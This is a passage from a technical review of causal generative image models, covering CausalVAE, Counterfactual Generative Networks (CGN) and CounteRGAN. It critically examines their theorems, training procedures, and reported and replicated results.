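A VAE can reproduce its training images well even if the entries in its codes have no clear meaning. For example, one entry might mix the pendulum's angle with the light's position. The main theorem in *CausalVAE* rules out this mixing of factors under certain conditions. If two versions of the model produce the same distribution of images for every set of labels, then each factor in one version matches the same factor in the other, except that it may be stretched or shifted. The noise vectors may still differ by an invertible linear transformation.

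The theorem assumes that the images come from a model of this form. The decoder must be differentiable with a Jacobian of full rank, which roughly means that any change in the factors changes the image. The theorem also places technical conditions on the pixel noise and the factors' distributions, and it requires every label to be nonzero.

The condition on labels looks too weak as stated. If every label equalled 1 in every image, the condition would hold, but the factors would have the same round bell curve for every image. One could then rotate the codes about the curve's centre, undo the rotation in the decoder, and get identical images from scrambled factors. Yang and colleagues cite this rotation problem as the reason an ordinary VAE is not identifiable. A later theorem by Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Causally Disentangled Representations via the Principle of Independent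 Causal Mechanisms*, explicitly requires the labels to take enough different values.

Even with that repair, the theorem covers the factors but not the arrows between them. In an appendix, *CausalVAE* concludes that A is identifiable up to a "linear equivalent class", then argues in a few sentences, without a proof, that the nonlinear mask layer and the labels remove the remaining ambiguity.

### Where the arrows come from

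Yang and colleagues present the learned graph as an advance over CausalGAN, but most of that learning uses only the table of labels. For the first ten epochs, training adjusts the graph's adjacency matrix A to minimise ‖u − Aᵀu‖², where u is the vector of labels, subject to H(A) = 0, and blocks all gradients to the rest of the network. Images can influence A afterwards, but only through factors that the loss ties to the labels.

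Images alone could not have identified the causal structure. Any decoder that takes z as input can be replaced by one that absorbs the causal layer, takes ε directly, and produces identical images. The survey by Komanduri and colleagues gives a numerical example with two factors and two observed values, in which a model with a causal arrow between the factors and a model without one produce exactly the same covariances.

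The labels give limited information about causal direction. In the face experiments, each label is −1 or 1. If the arrow runs from u₁ to u₂, the best weight is c, the average of the product u₁u₂, and the total squared error is 1 + (1 − c²). Reversing the arrow gives (1 − c²) + 1, so the pretraining loss for two such labels is the same in either direction. With more labels, different orders can give different totals, but the loss still depends only on these pairwise averages.

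For measured labels centred on zero, the total is lower when the arrow points at the label with the larger spread. Recording a shadow in millimetres rather than centimetres could therefore reverse an arrow. The rule makes sense in the special case of a linear model whose bell-curve noise terms all have equal variance, because an effect then varies more than its sole cause. *Learning Latent Structural Causal Models* (2022) cites a proof that the graph is identifiable in this case.

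In the published runs, the learned matrix A converged to the reference graph for gender, smile, open eyes and open mouth. For age, gender, baldness and beard, Yang and colleagues call the result "almost correct". However, the researchers chose the reference graph for faces themselves. The survey adds that the acyclicity penalty does not guarantee an accurate graph, since the learned graph may contain extra arrows.

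### Factors treated as independent given their labels

The third term of the objective uses a prior of the form p(z | u) = p(z₁ | u₁) × … × p(z_n | u_n), which treats the factors as independent once the labels are known. This does little harm for the pendulum, because the label for the angle is the angle itself and almost no variation remains once it is known. The assumption is harder to defend for yes-or-no labels. Among faces labelled "smiling", a broader smile presumably goes with a wider-open mouth. If smiling causes the mouth to open, that relationship should hold even among faces with the same label, but the prior cannot represent it.

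In *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2020) proved a related result for priors that treat the factors as unconditionally independent. If the true factors are causally linked, a model that separates them correctly cannot match such a prior, so its loss always includes a penalty for the mismatch. A model that mixes the factors can then reach a lower total loss unless the weight on the labels is high enough, and nobody knows the required weight in advance. The proof doesn't cover CausalVAE's prior, which depends on the labels. Shen and colleagues criticize CausalVAE for needing a full set of labels for every training image.

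DEAR uses the causal model itself as the prior. In one test, it kept most of its accuracy with labels for only a tenth of the images. In SCM-VAE, the prior for each factor depends on its own label and its parents' labels. In ICM-VAE, by Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, the prior depends on the parents' actual values. DCVAE, introduced in *Causal Flow-based Variational Auto-Encoder for Disentangled Causal Representation Learning* (Fan, Kou and Gao, 2023), improves the causal layer but keeps a factorised prior, with a mean and variance that training can adjust.

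| System | How parents affect a factor | Prior on the factors | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalVAE | Weighted sum with a mild nonlinearity, plus noise | Independent given the labels | Learned, largely from labels |
| DEAR | Weighted sum between two nonlinear transformations | The causal model itself | Causal order or a larger graph supplied, weights learned |
| SCM-VAE | Nonlinear function plus noise | Depends on own and parents' labels | Supplied |
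| ICM-VAE | Parents set the scale and shift of the noise | Depends on own label and parents' values | Supplied |
| DCVAE | Parents set the scale and shift of the encoder's output | Independent given the labels | Supplied |

All four successors need at least a causal order from the user. They improved the equations and in most cases the prior, but they gave up the feature that had distinguished CausalVAE from CausalGAN. (More recently, *FlexCausal* (2026) assigned a block of code entries to each factor and added flexible priors, again with labels as supervision.)

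### Label scores and intervention pictures

Yang and colleagues tested CausalVAE on two synthetic datasets, Pendulum and Flow, and on two sets of labels from CelebA. Pendulum has about 7,000 drawings, with shadows computed by trigonometry. Flow shows a ball in a cup of water with a hole in its side. A larger ball raises the water, and the water's height and the hole's position determine the jet that comes out.

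The main score in the CausalVAE paper is the maximal information coefficient (MIC), which measures how closely a learned factor tracks its label, whatever the shape of the relationship. The conditional VAE in the comparison also receives labels but has no causal layer.

| MIC, per cent (± standard error) | CausalVAE | Conditional VAE | β-VAE, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 95.1 ± 2.4 | 93.8 ± 3.3 | 22.6 ± 4.6 |
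| Flow | 72.1 ± 1.3 | 75.5 ± 2.3 | 23.6 ± 3.2 |
| CelebA, smile group | 83.7 ± 6.2 | 78.8 ± 10.9 | 22.5 ± 1.2 |
| CelebA, beard group | 92.3 ± 5.6 | 89.8 ± 6.2 | 22.4 ± 1.9 |

Labels account for nearly all of the improvement. The causal layer changes scores by only a few points in either direction. Where CausalVAE is ahead, the gap is smaller than either model's standard error. The gap is larger than both standard errors only on Flow, where the conditional VAE is ahead. MIC is also unsuitable for detecting a causal layer. As the survey notes, it doesn't capture whether causal factors are disentangled, and an entry for shadow length could score well while also encoding the pendulum's angle.

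The intervention pictures are more informative than the MIC scores. When Yang and colleagues fixed the pendulum's angle in CausalVAE, the shadow moved and changed length as physics requires. On Flow, enlarging the ball raised the water and changed the jet, while changing the water's height left the ball alone. The conditional VAE had a higher MIC on Flow, but changing the water's height or the jet in that model also changed the ball, which makes no physical sense. On faces, changing the smile in CausalVAE also changed the mouth, but changing the mouth did not change the smile.

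Some of this success is built in, because the layer cannot carry a change from an effect back to its cause. If training had learned an arrow from mouth to smile, the pictures would have shown the reverse just as clearly. The pictures are evidence that the decoder respects the layer's arrows, but the arrows themselves need separate support. The Flow result is also puzzling, because the ball affects the jet only through the water's height, and a change to the ball should not have reached the jet in a single pass through the mask layer. Either A contained an extra arrow, the program did more than the paper describes, or some information leaked between the codes. Yang and colleagues edited images from the training set and did not count how often the edits worked.

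The ICM-VAE experiments later provided better evidence for the layer. Komanduri and colleagues used a disentanglement score that approaches 1 when each part of the code helps predict only one true factor. On Pendulum, a VAE with labels but no causal layer scored 0.483, CausalVAE 0.885 and ICM-VAE 0.997. On Flow, they scored 0.730, 0.819 and 0.988. SCM-VAE scored only 0.764 on Pendulum despite its more causal prior, so such a prior doesn't automatically improve disentanglement.

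### Why the pictures blur

VAE images tend to look blurry with or without a causal layer. The reconstruction term usually amounts to squared error per pixel, which is minimised by the average of all the images a code might stand for. Suppose a strand of hair makes a pixel black (0) half the time and the skin behind it makes it white (1) the other half, and the code doesn't record which. Guessing 0 or 1 gives an average squared error of 0.5, while grey (0.5) gives 0.25, so training produces grey. The KL terms make this worse by limiting how much detail a code can hold.

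The causal layer doesn't necessarily make images blurrier. For any graph without cycles, I − Aᵀ is invertible, so the layer transforms ε without losing information. The extra penalties could still reduce sharpness, because the model is trained to minimize them as well as reconstruction error. Yang and colleagues could have measured this on CelebA, where the conditional VAE had the same encoder and decoder design and code size as CausalVAE, but they scored the two models only on agreement with labels.

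This design leaves no room for anything unlabelled. On faces, the code has 4 × 32 = 128 numbers, and every one belongs to one of four concepts. Hair colour, background and identity have to share space with gender, smile, eyes and mouth, so overwriting the smile may also erase some of the person's other features. Fan and colleagues gave this as one reason for leaving CausalVAE out of their comparison. Shen and colleagues avoided the problem in DEAR by adding code entries outside the causal graph, and trained with a discriminator to allow more realistic images. Fan and colleagues also added entries for the rest of the image, but still found their pendulum pictures less clear than those of a rival system. They proposed a better decoder, which would leave the causal part unchanged.

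### CausalVAE as a baseline in 2026

*Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) used CausalVAE as a baseline for learning causal structure from pixels. The paper's own system is given the meaning of each variable but not the graph. It intervenes in a simulator and uses the results to orient the arrows. On eight tasks with dominoes, gears, springs and robots, CausalVAE's graphs had 3 to 11 wrong, missing or reversed arrows. The new system's graphs had 0 to 9, and fewer than CausalVAE's on every task.

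The gap was much wider when Ding and colleagues measured how well each model predicts the average state of the other variables after an intervention. On a domino scene with seven variables, CausalVAE's error was 14 times that of the new system, and 78 times for larger interventions. Yet the pixel error of CausalVAE's counterfactual images was only 1.7 times as high. Most of the pixels in the scene don't depend on the intervention, so an image can have a low pixel error and still show the wrong domino falling.

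These ratios describe particular implementations. Each system's errors cover only the queries it could execute, so the systems may have been scored on different queries. Ding and colleagues also had to adapt CausalVAE to new images, and they note that its original code handles interventions on the first two concepts differently from those on the last two.

A smaller test with four dominoes under simulated physics is easier to interpret, although it used two training runs. CausalVAE had labels for 1,280 images and the new system had labels for 512. CausalVAE had the lower pixel error when the requested change kept a domino upright (1.05 against 1.28, in thousandths), but the higher error when it made one fall (1.52 against 0.48). A falling domino can topple others in a chain, and a layer that passes changes only to direct children would probably handle such chains poorly, though Ding and colleagues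 did not test that explanation.

Ding and colleagues also retrained CausalVAE's decoder to reconstruct ordinary images more accurately. It did, but the error of its counterfactual images rose from 1.29 to 2.27. They warn that "sharper images alone are insufficient" for a causal interpretation. They suggest using a separate program to read the image and check that the chosen variable took its new value, that its descendants responded correctly and that nothing else changed.

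## Counterfactual Generative Networks and the split into shape, texture and background

CausalGAN and CausalVAE learned from photographs that people had labelled with attributes such as "male" or "smiling". Labels for an object's shape or texture are much harder to get. *Counterfactual Generative Networks* (Sauer and Geiger, 2021) describes a generator, CGN, that separates shape, texture and background using only class labels such as "ostrich" or "teapot". It has one network for each factor and a fixed rule for combining their outputs. A user can ask for the shape of an ostrich with the texture of a strawberry in an underwater scene.

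Sauer and Geiger wanted to train image classifiers on pictures that combine shapes, textures and backgrounds at random. If most photographs of cows show green pastures, a classifier may learn to recognise the grass and then miss a purple cow on the moon. Random combinations would make that shortcut useless.

The causal model has four equations:

- M = f_shape(Y₁, U₁)
- F = f_texture(Y₂, U₂)
- B = f_background(Y₃, U₃)
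- X = C(M, F, B)

M is a mask that marks where the object is, F is the object's surface, B is the scene behind it and X is the finished image. Each Y is a class label and each U is noise. No arrows connect M, F and B, so they are independent mechanisms, and a user can change one without changing the others. Sauer and Geiger assume this structure and don't test it against alternatives.

CGN makes a counterfactual image by keeping the noise and changing one or more of the labels. The noise is already known, as it is for faces that CausalGAN generates, so the result is a strict counterfactual within CGN's own model. Elsewhere, the paper describes drawing fresh noise for each mechanism as well, which gives a new combination rather than an altered version of one image. CGN has no encoder, so it cannot start from a given photograph.

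### Three copies of BigGAN

The main version of CGN covers the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It builds on BigGAN, a conditional GAN trained on the same classes. Each of the three mechanisms starts as a copy of the trained BigGAN, and further training pulls the copies in different directions. A fourth BigGAN stays frozen and supplies target images. One round of training goes as follows:

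1. The program draws noise u and a class y, and gives the same u and y to all four networks.
2. The shape network draws a picture. U2-Net, a ready-made network that outlines the most conspicuous object in an image, turns it into the mask m. One penalty pushes every value in the mask towards 0 or 1. Another keeps the average of the mask between 0.1 and 0.9, so the object can neither vanish nor fill the frame.
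3. The background network draws b, and U2-Net looks for an object in it. The loss falls as U2-Net finds less, so over the course of training the object shrinks and disappears, and the network learns to fill the hole with scenery.
4. The texture network draws f, and the composer assembles m, f and b into one image.
5. From the assembled image, the program cuts 36 patches of 15 × 15 pixels where the mask is closest to 1. It arranges them in a 6 × 6 grid and enlarges the grid to full size. A perceptual loss, which compares features extracted by a trained classifier instead of raw pixels, pulls f towards this grid. The scenery in f gradually turns into more of the object's surface.
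6. A reconstruction loss compares the assembled image with the frozen BigGAN's image for the same u and y.

The published formula for the penalty on the mask's average doesn't match its description. The formula is max(0, τ − average) + max(0, average − τ), with τ = 0.1. This equals |average − 0.1|, so it would push every object towards filling a tenth of the frame. Replacing the last τ with 1 − τ gives the range that Sauer and Geiger describe, from 0.1 to 0.9. Their trained masks average about 0.3, which fits the corrected formula.

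### What one pixel can and cannot show

The composer is a fixed formula with nothing to learn:

x = m ∘ f + (1 − m) ∘ b,

where ∘ multiplies pixel by pixel. Take a pixel where the texture has brightness 200 and the background has brightness 40.

| Mask value | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 1 × 200 + 0 × 40 | 200 |
| m = 0.5 | 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 40 | 120 |
| m = 0 | 0 × 200 + 1 × 40 | 40 |

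Where m = 1, changing the background does not change the object's pixels. Neither CausalGAN nor CausalVAE can guarantee this for any part of an image.

The same formula rules out a cast shadow. If the object should darken the ground beside it from 40 to 20, m = 0 leaves the pixel at 40, and reaching 20 with f = 200 would take m = −0.125, but m can't be negative. The background network could paint the shadow into b, but it doesn't receive the object's shape as input, so an ostrich's shadow would remain after a teapot replaced the ostrich. Alternatively, the mask could include the shadow as part of the object, but then changing the object's texture to strawberry would also change the shadow's.

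Reflections in water and coloured light cast on an object by its surroundings raise the same problem. Glass is also difficult, because a half-transparent vase needs m near 0.5, which the mask penalty discourages, and real glass distorts the scene behind it as well as dimming it.

Sauer and Geiger suggest adding a small refinement network after the composer to improve realism. Such a network might learn to draw shadows, but it could also alter the object whenever the background changed, so the guarantee about the object's pixels would be lost.

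Blending also leaves the split undetermined. A pixel of brightness 120 may come from an even mix of 200 and 40, from a texture of 120 with m = 1, or from a background of 120 with m = 0. All three match the target image perfectly, so the reconstruction loss is the same for each. The split therefore depends on U2-Net, the patch grid and the saliency loss, which reflect what the researchers meant by "shape", "texture" and "background".

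### A surrogate for a black-box generator

On ImageNet, CGN is trained to match BigGAN's images instead of real photographs. This makes it a surrogate for a black-box generator, although Sauer and Geiger don't present it as one. They used BigGAN as a teacher because training against real photographs with a discriminator did not scale to ImageNet. CausalGAN and CausalVAE were trained without a teacher model.

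The paper doesn't report how much CGN's images differ from BigGAN's for new noise vectors. Its Inception Scores rate each generator's output separately and don't compare the images in pairs.

Some of BigGAN's images have structural faults, such as elephants with eight legs, and in some cases the corresponding CGN image has the right number. Sauer and Geiger suspect that the shape network learns a general outline for each class and smooths out the oddities. This improves the pictures but makes the CGN a worse surrogate for BigGAN, because a model that doesn't draw the extra legs can't help explain why BigGAN draws them.

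Even a perfect match would be little evidence of how BigGAN works inside, because any image fits the formula if m is 1 everywhere and f is the whole picture. Also, BigGAN can supply targets only when all three mechanisms receive the same label, because it cannot draw, for example, a teapot with elephant skin. The recombined images, which are the purpose of the system, therefore cannot be compared with any BigGAN output.

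There is some direct evidence that BigGAN separates objects from backgrounds. Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, found a direction in BigGAN's noise space that turns the background white and leaves the object almost unchanged. Voynov, Morozov and Babenko (2020), in *Object Segmentation Without Labels with Large-Scale Generative Models*, found a similar direction in BigBiGAN, which was trained without class labels, and *Finding an Unsupervised Image Segmenter in Each of Your Deep Generative Models* (2021) extends the search to arbitrary GANs. However, fading out a background is a weaker ability than replacing it, and none of this work separates shape from texture. CGN's split between object and background therefore has partial support inside BigGAN, while its split between shape and texture appears to come from CGN's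 own losses.

### What the separation costs in realism

Sauer and Geiger measured how much their model's structure reduced the realism of its images, which the CausalGAN and CausalVAE papers did not do. They removed one loss at a time and recorded the IS of the assembled images and the average mask value. Two teams from the University of Amsterdam later tried to replicate the paper: Bagad, Hilders and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of “Counterfactual Generative Networks”*, and Ankit, Ambekar and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Counterfactual Generative Networks*. Bagad and colleagues repeated the test of removing each loss in turn.

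| Version | IS, original | IS, Bagad and colleagues | Mask average, original | Mask average, Bagad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 202.9 | – | – | – |
| CGN with all losses | 130.2 | 156.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Without shape loss | 85.9 | 100.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Without texture loss | 198.4 | 186.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Without background loss | 195.6 | 200.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Without reconstruction loss | 38.4 | 19.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

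(The original table prints the mask averages with per cent signs, but the text treats them as fractions, which is the only reading that makes sense.)

The full system's score is 36 per cent below BigGAN's. Dropping the texture or background loss recovers nearly all of the difference, but only because the system no longer separates shape, texture and background. Without the texture loss, the mask in the original experiment spread over almost the whole frame, so the texture network could output the BigGAN image it started with and the other two networks contributed almost nothing. Without the background loss, the mask shrank and the background network similarly produced most of the image.

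Some of the structure helps realism. Adding the shape loss to the other three raised the score from 85.9 to 130.2, because without it the mask takes intermediate values and the object's texture mixes with the background. Sauer and Geiger attribute the overall loss of realism to their constraints and the simplified composer. The experiment can't separate these two causes, because a mask near 0 or 1 everywhere bypasses both the composer and the constraint.

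The size of the drop is uncertain too. The original paper doesn't state how many images went into each score, and the IS depends on that number. Bagad and colleagues chose 2,000 images because this gave scores like the published ones, so the similarity is partly a result of that choice. Ankit and colleagues scored the released CGN with increasing numbers of images and saw the IS level off at about 198. That would be almost no drop from BigGAN's 202.9, but they didn't score BigGAN with the same program. The comparison within the table is safer because Bagad and colleagues held the image count constant. They still found that the full system scored 30 to 45 points below the versions without a texture or background loss. Separation probably reduces realism, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

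Bagad and colleagues did not reproduce the mask collapse when they trained without the texture loss. Their mask average was 0.4, which looks healthy, but the texture images still contained scenery, so the separation had failed. They conclude that the IS and the mask average may not be enough to show that each loss is necessary.

None of these scores applies to the counterfactual images. The Inception classifier should have low confidence in any label for a teapot with elephant skin, so even a flawless picture of one would score badly. Sauer and Geiger therefore judged these images by eye and found that they had high visual fidelity. Bagad and colleagues could easily recognise the three factors in their own samples but called the pictures "highly unrealistic".

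Both the original paper and the replications describe typical failures:

- For small objects, such as a bird high in the sky, the patches for the texture grid include scenery. The "texture" of the bird is then largely sky.
- Traces of large objects, such as a dog's snout, can remain in the background. Sauer and Geiger say that the new object will cover them, but an hourglass may not cover everything that a dog left behind.
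- Intricate surfaces such as a crossword puzzle come out badly, and so do crowded scenes such as a sweet shop, where there is no single object to cut out.
- For classes such as "cliff dwelling", Ankit and colleagues got images with no visible subject.

Training took longer than reported. Sauer and Geiger report 12 hours on a single graphics card, compared with up to 48 hours on 512 processor cores for BigGAN. Ankit and colleagues estimated 167 to 200 hours with the default settings and gave up. Bagad and colleagues also faced more than 200 hours until they found a second settings file in the released code, which cut the time to about 20 hours.

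### Classifiers trained on recombined pictures

Sauer and Geiger first tested the counterfactual images on three coloured or patterned versions of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In the training images, the colour or pattern indicates the digit. In the test images it is random, so only the shape helps, and guessing gives 10 per cent accuracy. CGN does not need BigGAN for these small images. A second texture network replaces the background network, and a layer in the texture networks shuffles patches to destroy the shape.

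| Training images (test accuracy, per cent) | Coloured digits | Coloured digits and backgrounds | Patterned digits and backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 35.9 | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| Original and ordinary GAN | 40.7 | 10.8 | 10.4 |
| Original and CGN | 95.1 | 89.0 | 85.7 |
| Original and CGN, Bagad and colleagues | 95.9 | 85.5 | 62.8 |
| Original and CGN, Ankit and colleagues, released CGN | 97.0 | 92.3 | 88.4 |
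| Original and CGN, Ankit and colleagues, CGN retrained | 69.0 | 88.5 | 72.9 |

The ordinary GAN serves as a control. The images it adds keep the link between colour and digit, and they barely improve the classifier, so CGN's advantage comes from breaking that link. The last row shows that the result depends on training CGN well, which is harder than the paper suggests. Bagad and colleagues found that some digit masks collapsed into a black disc with a white border, and they fixed most cases by penalising mask pixels near the edge of the image.

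A person still has to decide that shape is the factor to trust. In an appendix, Sauer and Geiger tried to infer this from data. They trained one classifier per factor on recombined digits and tested each on images in which colour matched the digit 90, 95 or 100 per cent of the time. The shape classifier's accuracy stayed at 85 per cent in all three tests, while the background classifier's rose from 82 to 90 per cent. Because the background classifier was sometimes more accurate, only the stability of the shape classifier's accuracy identified shape as the cause.

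For ImageNet, Sauer and Geiger gave a standard classifier, ResNet-50, three output heads, one each for shape, texture and background. Each head is trained on recombined images to predict the class that supplied its factor and ignore the other two. On real photographs, the classifier averages the heads' outputs. To test what each head relied on, Sauer and Geiger used the cue-conflict test by Geirhos and others. Its images combine the outline of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. "Shape bias" is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture.

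| Shape bias, per cent | Ordinary classifier | Shape head | Texture head | Background head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauer and Geiger | 21.4 | 54.8 | 16.7 | 22.9 |
| Bagad and colleagues, small ImageNet | – | 49.1 | 20.5 | 25.7 |
| Ankit and colleagues, small ImageNet | 48.1 | 47.0 | 37.0 | 47.0 |

In the original experiment, the heads differ as intended, and the combined classifier's accuracy on ImageNet falls only from 76.1 to 74.0 per cent. Both replications lacked the resources to train on the full ImageNet, so they used a version with about 35,000 photographs. Bagad and colleagues saw the same pattern as the original, but Ankit and colleagues found that the shape head was no better than an ordinary classifier. However, Ankit and colleagues' combined classifier got only 11 per cent of test photographs right, compared with 73 per cent for the ordinary one, so something had gone wrong in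 training and their result is weak evidence against CGN.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise the test itself in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, pointing out that shape bias is only a ratio. A model that gets 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures right has the same bias as one that gets 80 and 20 per cent. CGN's shape head may have scored 54.8 because it recognises more shapes or because it recognises fewer textures, and the published figure doesn't show which.

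Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, question what the low baseline of 21.4 means, because the test images spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives texture an unfair advantage. They instead removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when they smoothed away the texture. It kept 83 per cent when they shuffled large pieces of the image, but only 28 per cent when they shuffled small ones. On this evidence, the classifier relies mostly on local shape, meaning small parts and contours.

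CGN's three factors don't include local shape. The mask holds only the object's outline, and everything inside it belongs to the "texture". Sauer and Geiger used whole patches on ImageNet to preserve details such as the position of an eye. If a classifier's prediction changes when CGN's texture is changed, the classifier may have relied on the surface pattern or on the eyes, and it is impossible to tell from the image which.

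For backgrounds, Sauer and Geiger used a test by Xiao and others that pastes objects onto new scenes. The "background gap" is the difference in accuracy between scenes typical of the object's class and random scenes. Training on CGN images made the classifier less dependent on backgrounds, reducing the gap from 7.3 to 3.3 points, but mostly because accuracy on typical scenes fell from 86.2 to 83.4 per cent. Accuracy on random scenes rose only slightly, from 78.9 to 80.1 per cent. Bagad and colleagues got a gap of 4.9 points on the small ImageNet.

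The CGN classifier also did worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 on three further sets of unusual images. On sketches, for example, it scored 11.8 per cent, against 24.1 for the ResNet-50. The small training set may again be the cause, since the CGN classifier was also 19 points behind on ordinary photographs.

All these experiments retrain a classifier to rely on a chosen factor rather than explain an existing one. CGN's images could also be used to explain an existing classifier, by running it on thousands of random combinations and counting how often its output matches the label for shape, texture or background. Sauer and Geiger illustrate the idea with a single image, an ostrich with strawberry texture that an ordinary classifier labels "strawberry", but they don't report such a count.

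### More factors and smaller networks

Sauer and Geiger acknowledge that their split fails for scenes with several objects and for medical images, which may have no clear foreground. In *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022) object more generally to fixing the number and kind of factors in advance. Their alternative, CONIC, edits one labelled attribute at a time. To make digits red, for example, it trains one network to turn sevens of other colours into red sevens and another to reverse the change. Two further networks check that the colour has changed and that the digit has not. The trained editor can then turn a green three red.

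CONIC edits existing images, which CGN cannot do, but unlike CGN it needs attribute labels. Its networks contain no causal graph. Reddy and colleagues use a graph only to work out which edits would break misleading correlations, so CONIC's images are counterfactual in the looser sense.

They compared the two systems on digit sets similar to Sauer and Geiger's, but with low digits always thin and high digits always thick in the training images. Classifiers trained with CONIC's images added reached 65.6, 92.4 and 77.7 per cent accuracy on the three sets. With CGN's images they reached 42.2, 47.5 and 43.8 per cent, which on the first set was worse than adding no images (46.4). A likely reason is that CGN's mask holds both a digit's identity and its thickness, so CGN cannot vary one without the other. Poor training may also have contributed, given the trouble both replications had. CONIC needed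 1 to 3 minutes of computing for each edited factor, and CGN needed more than 100 minutes.

On celebrity faces, the task was to recognise blond hair on men, a rare combination. CONIC raised accuracy from 70.6 to 79.6 per cent, while CGN lowered it slightly to 69.3. Reddy and colleagues used only 1,000 images from CGN and 10,000 from CONIC, but adding more CGN images lowered accuracy further. CGN divides a portrait into shape, texture and background, and has no separate factor for hair colour.

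The other common complaint about CGN is its size. Komanduri and colleagues call it computationally demanding because every mechanism contains a BigGAN. In *SKDCGN*, Ambekar, Tafuro and colleagues (2022) tried to shrink it by distillation, training small networks to copy the outputs of large ones. They generated a million sample images with the trained CGN and fitted one small network to each mechanism. The shape network learned to draw masks directly, without U2-Net. The three small networks have 19.2 million parameters in total, compared with 267.6 million for CGN, although CGN's total includes the fourth BigGAN, which it needs only during training.

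SKDCGN is therefore a surrogate for a surrogate, but the system it imitates has three separate parts. Ambekar and colleagues also compared the outputs of the small networks with those of the originals on the same inputs. On ImageNet, the small networks reproduced masks and backgrounds fairly well and textures worst. They also failed to produce usable images from new random noise. Ambekar and colleagues suspect that the networks were too small, or that they had learned only the inputs they were trained on. One of their suggestions for future work is a composer that learns how to combine the three parts.

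## CounteRGAN and counterfactual images without a causal graph

CounteRGAN (also spelled CounterGAN) contains no causal graph, and it explains a classifier rather than an image generator. Nemirovsky, Thiebaut and colleagues (2021) designed it to find changes to an input that flip a classifier's decision, such as the changes to a loan application that would get it approved. It is often listed with CausalGAN and CGN. Kirilenko and colleagues describe it a few lines away from CGN, although their survey covers only non-causal methods. It is a useful comparison here because it can produce realistic edits without a graph, but some of those edits could never happen.

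### A generator that outputs only the change

CounteRGAN's generator G takes a real image x and outputs a "residual", a grid of positive and negative numbers the size of the image. Adding the residual to the original gives the edited image, x + G(x). To turn a 9 into a 4, for example, the residual mostly has to erase the top of the loop. D is the discriminator, and C_t is the score that the classifier under study gives to the target class t. The classifier itself stays fixed. Training uses the value function

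V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(x + G(x)))] + E[log(1 − C_t(x + G(x)))] + α‖G(x)‖₁ + β‖G(x)‖₂².

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. The first two terms come from an ordinary GAN. The third falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the target class, and the last two penalise large changes. Without the third term, the generator could output zeros and leave every image unchanged, since the input images are already real.

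CounteRGAN's generator receives no class label, so each target class needs its own generator. *Fast Real-time Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhao, 2020) described a similar residual generator two months before the first version of CounteRGAN appeared. In Zhao's version, the user chooses the target class.

### Classifiers with hidden gradients

The third term requires the classifier's gradients, which record how its score responds to a small change in each pixel. An outsider, such as a bank's customer, may see only the scores. For this case, Nemirovsky and colleagues drop the third term and weight the first by the scores of the real images:

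V = Σ C_t(xᵢ) log D(xᵢ) / Σ C_t(xᵢ) + (1/N) Σ log(1 − D(xᵢ + G(xᵢ))) + penalty.

The discriminator now learns to treat an image as real mainly when the classifier assigns it to the target class. Nemirovsky and colleagues proved that if the discriminator always reaches its optimum and the generator is flexible enough, the distribution of edited images converges to C_t(x) · p(x), rescaled to sum to 1, where p is the distribution of real images.

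The theorem's proof leaves out the penalty on the size of the change, and without that penalty nothing links an edited image to its original. A generator that replaced every 7 with an unrelated 4 would satisfy the theorem. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an edit changes the classifier's decision. If half of the real inputs score 0.8 and half score 0.4, weighting by score gives them shares of two thirds and one third, so a third of the edited inputs would still fall below a threshold of 0.5.

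This version also has a problem as an explanation of the classifier, because its training runs the classifier only on real images, never on edited ones. If the classifier scores real 4s near 1 and all other digits near 0, the generator just learns what 4s look like. Another classifier that relied on different features but gave the training images the same scores would lead to the same generator.

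### Results on handwritten digits

Nemirovsky and colleagues first tested CounteRGAN on MNIST, trying to turn each of the 10,000 test digits into a 4. To measure realism, they trained a separate autoencoder on real digits and recorded its error in reconstructing each edited image, counting a lower error as more realistic. They compared CounteRGAN with an ordinary GAN that outputs whole images and with two methods that run a new search for every input. One search follows the classifier's gradients, and the other also pulls the image towards a typical example of the target class.

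| Method | Average rise in score for "4" | Reconstruction error | Size of change | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 0.83 | 4.56 | 20.6 | 4.1 s |
| Prototype search | 0.43 | 4.58 | 54.2 | 5.4 s |
| Ordinary GAN | 0.69 | 4.50 | 152.0 | 13 ms |
| CounteRGAN | 0.80 | 3.95 | 79.5 | 13 ms |
| Gradient search, gradients hidden | 0.45 | 3.94 | 31.9 | 8.5 s |
| Prototype search, gradients hidden | 0.41 | 3.58 | 48.8 | 30.2 s |
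| CounteRGAN, gradients hidden | 0.85 | 4.37 | 73.0 | 14 ms |

When gradients were known, CounteRGAN's images had the lowest error. The ordinary GAN produced much the same 4 whatever digit it received, which explains its very large changes. CounteRGAN's residual design may have prevented this collapse, but its penalty on large changes may have done so too, since the description of the ordinary GAN doesn't mention one. Gradient search made the smallest changes, but the results resembled adversarial examples.

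When gradients were hidden, both rivals had lower errors than CounteRGAN, with prototype search at 3.58 and CounteRGAN at 4.37. But real test digits have an average error of 3.89, so an error of 3.58 can't mean "more realistic" in the ordinary sense. A program that returned every digit unchanged would have an error of 3.89, lower than both versions of CounteRGAN. The rivals also raised the classifier's score only about half as much as CounteRGAN did.

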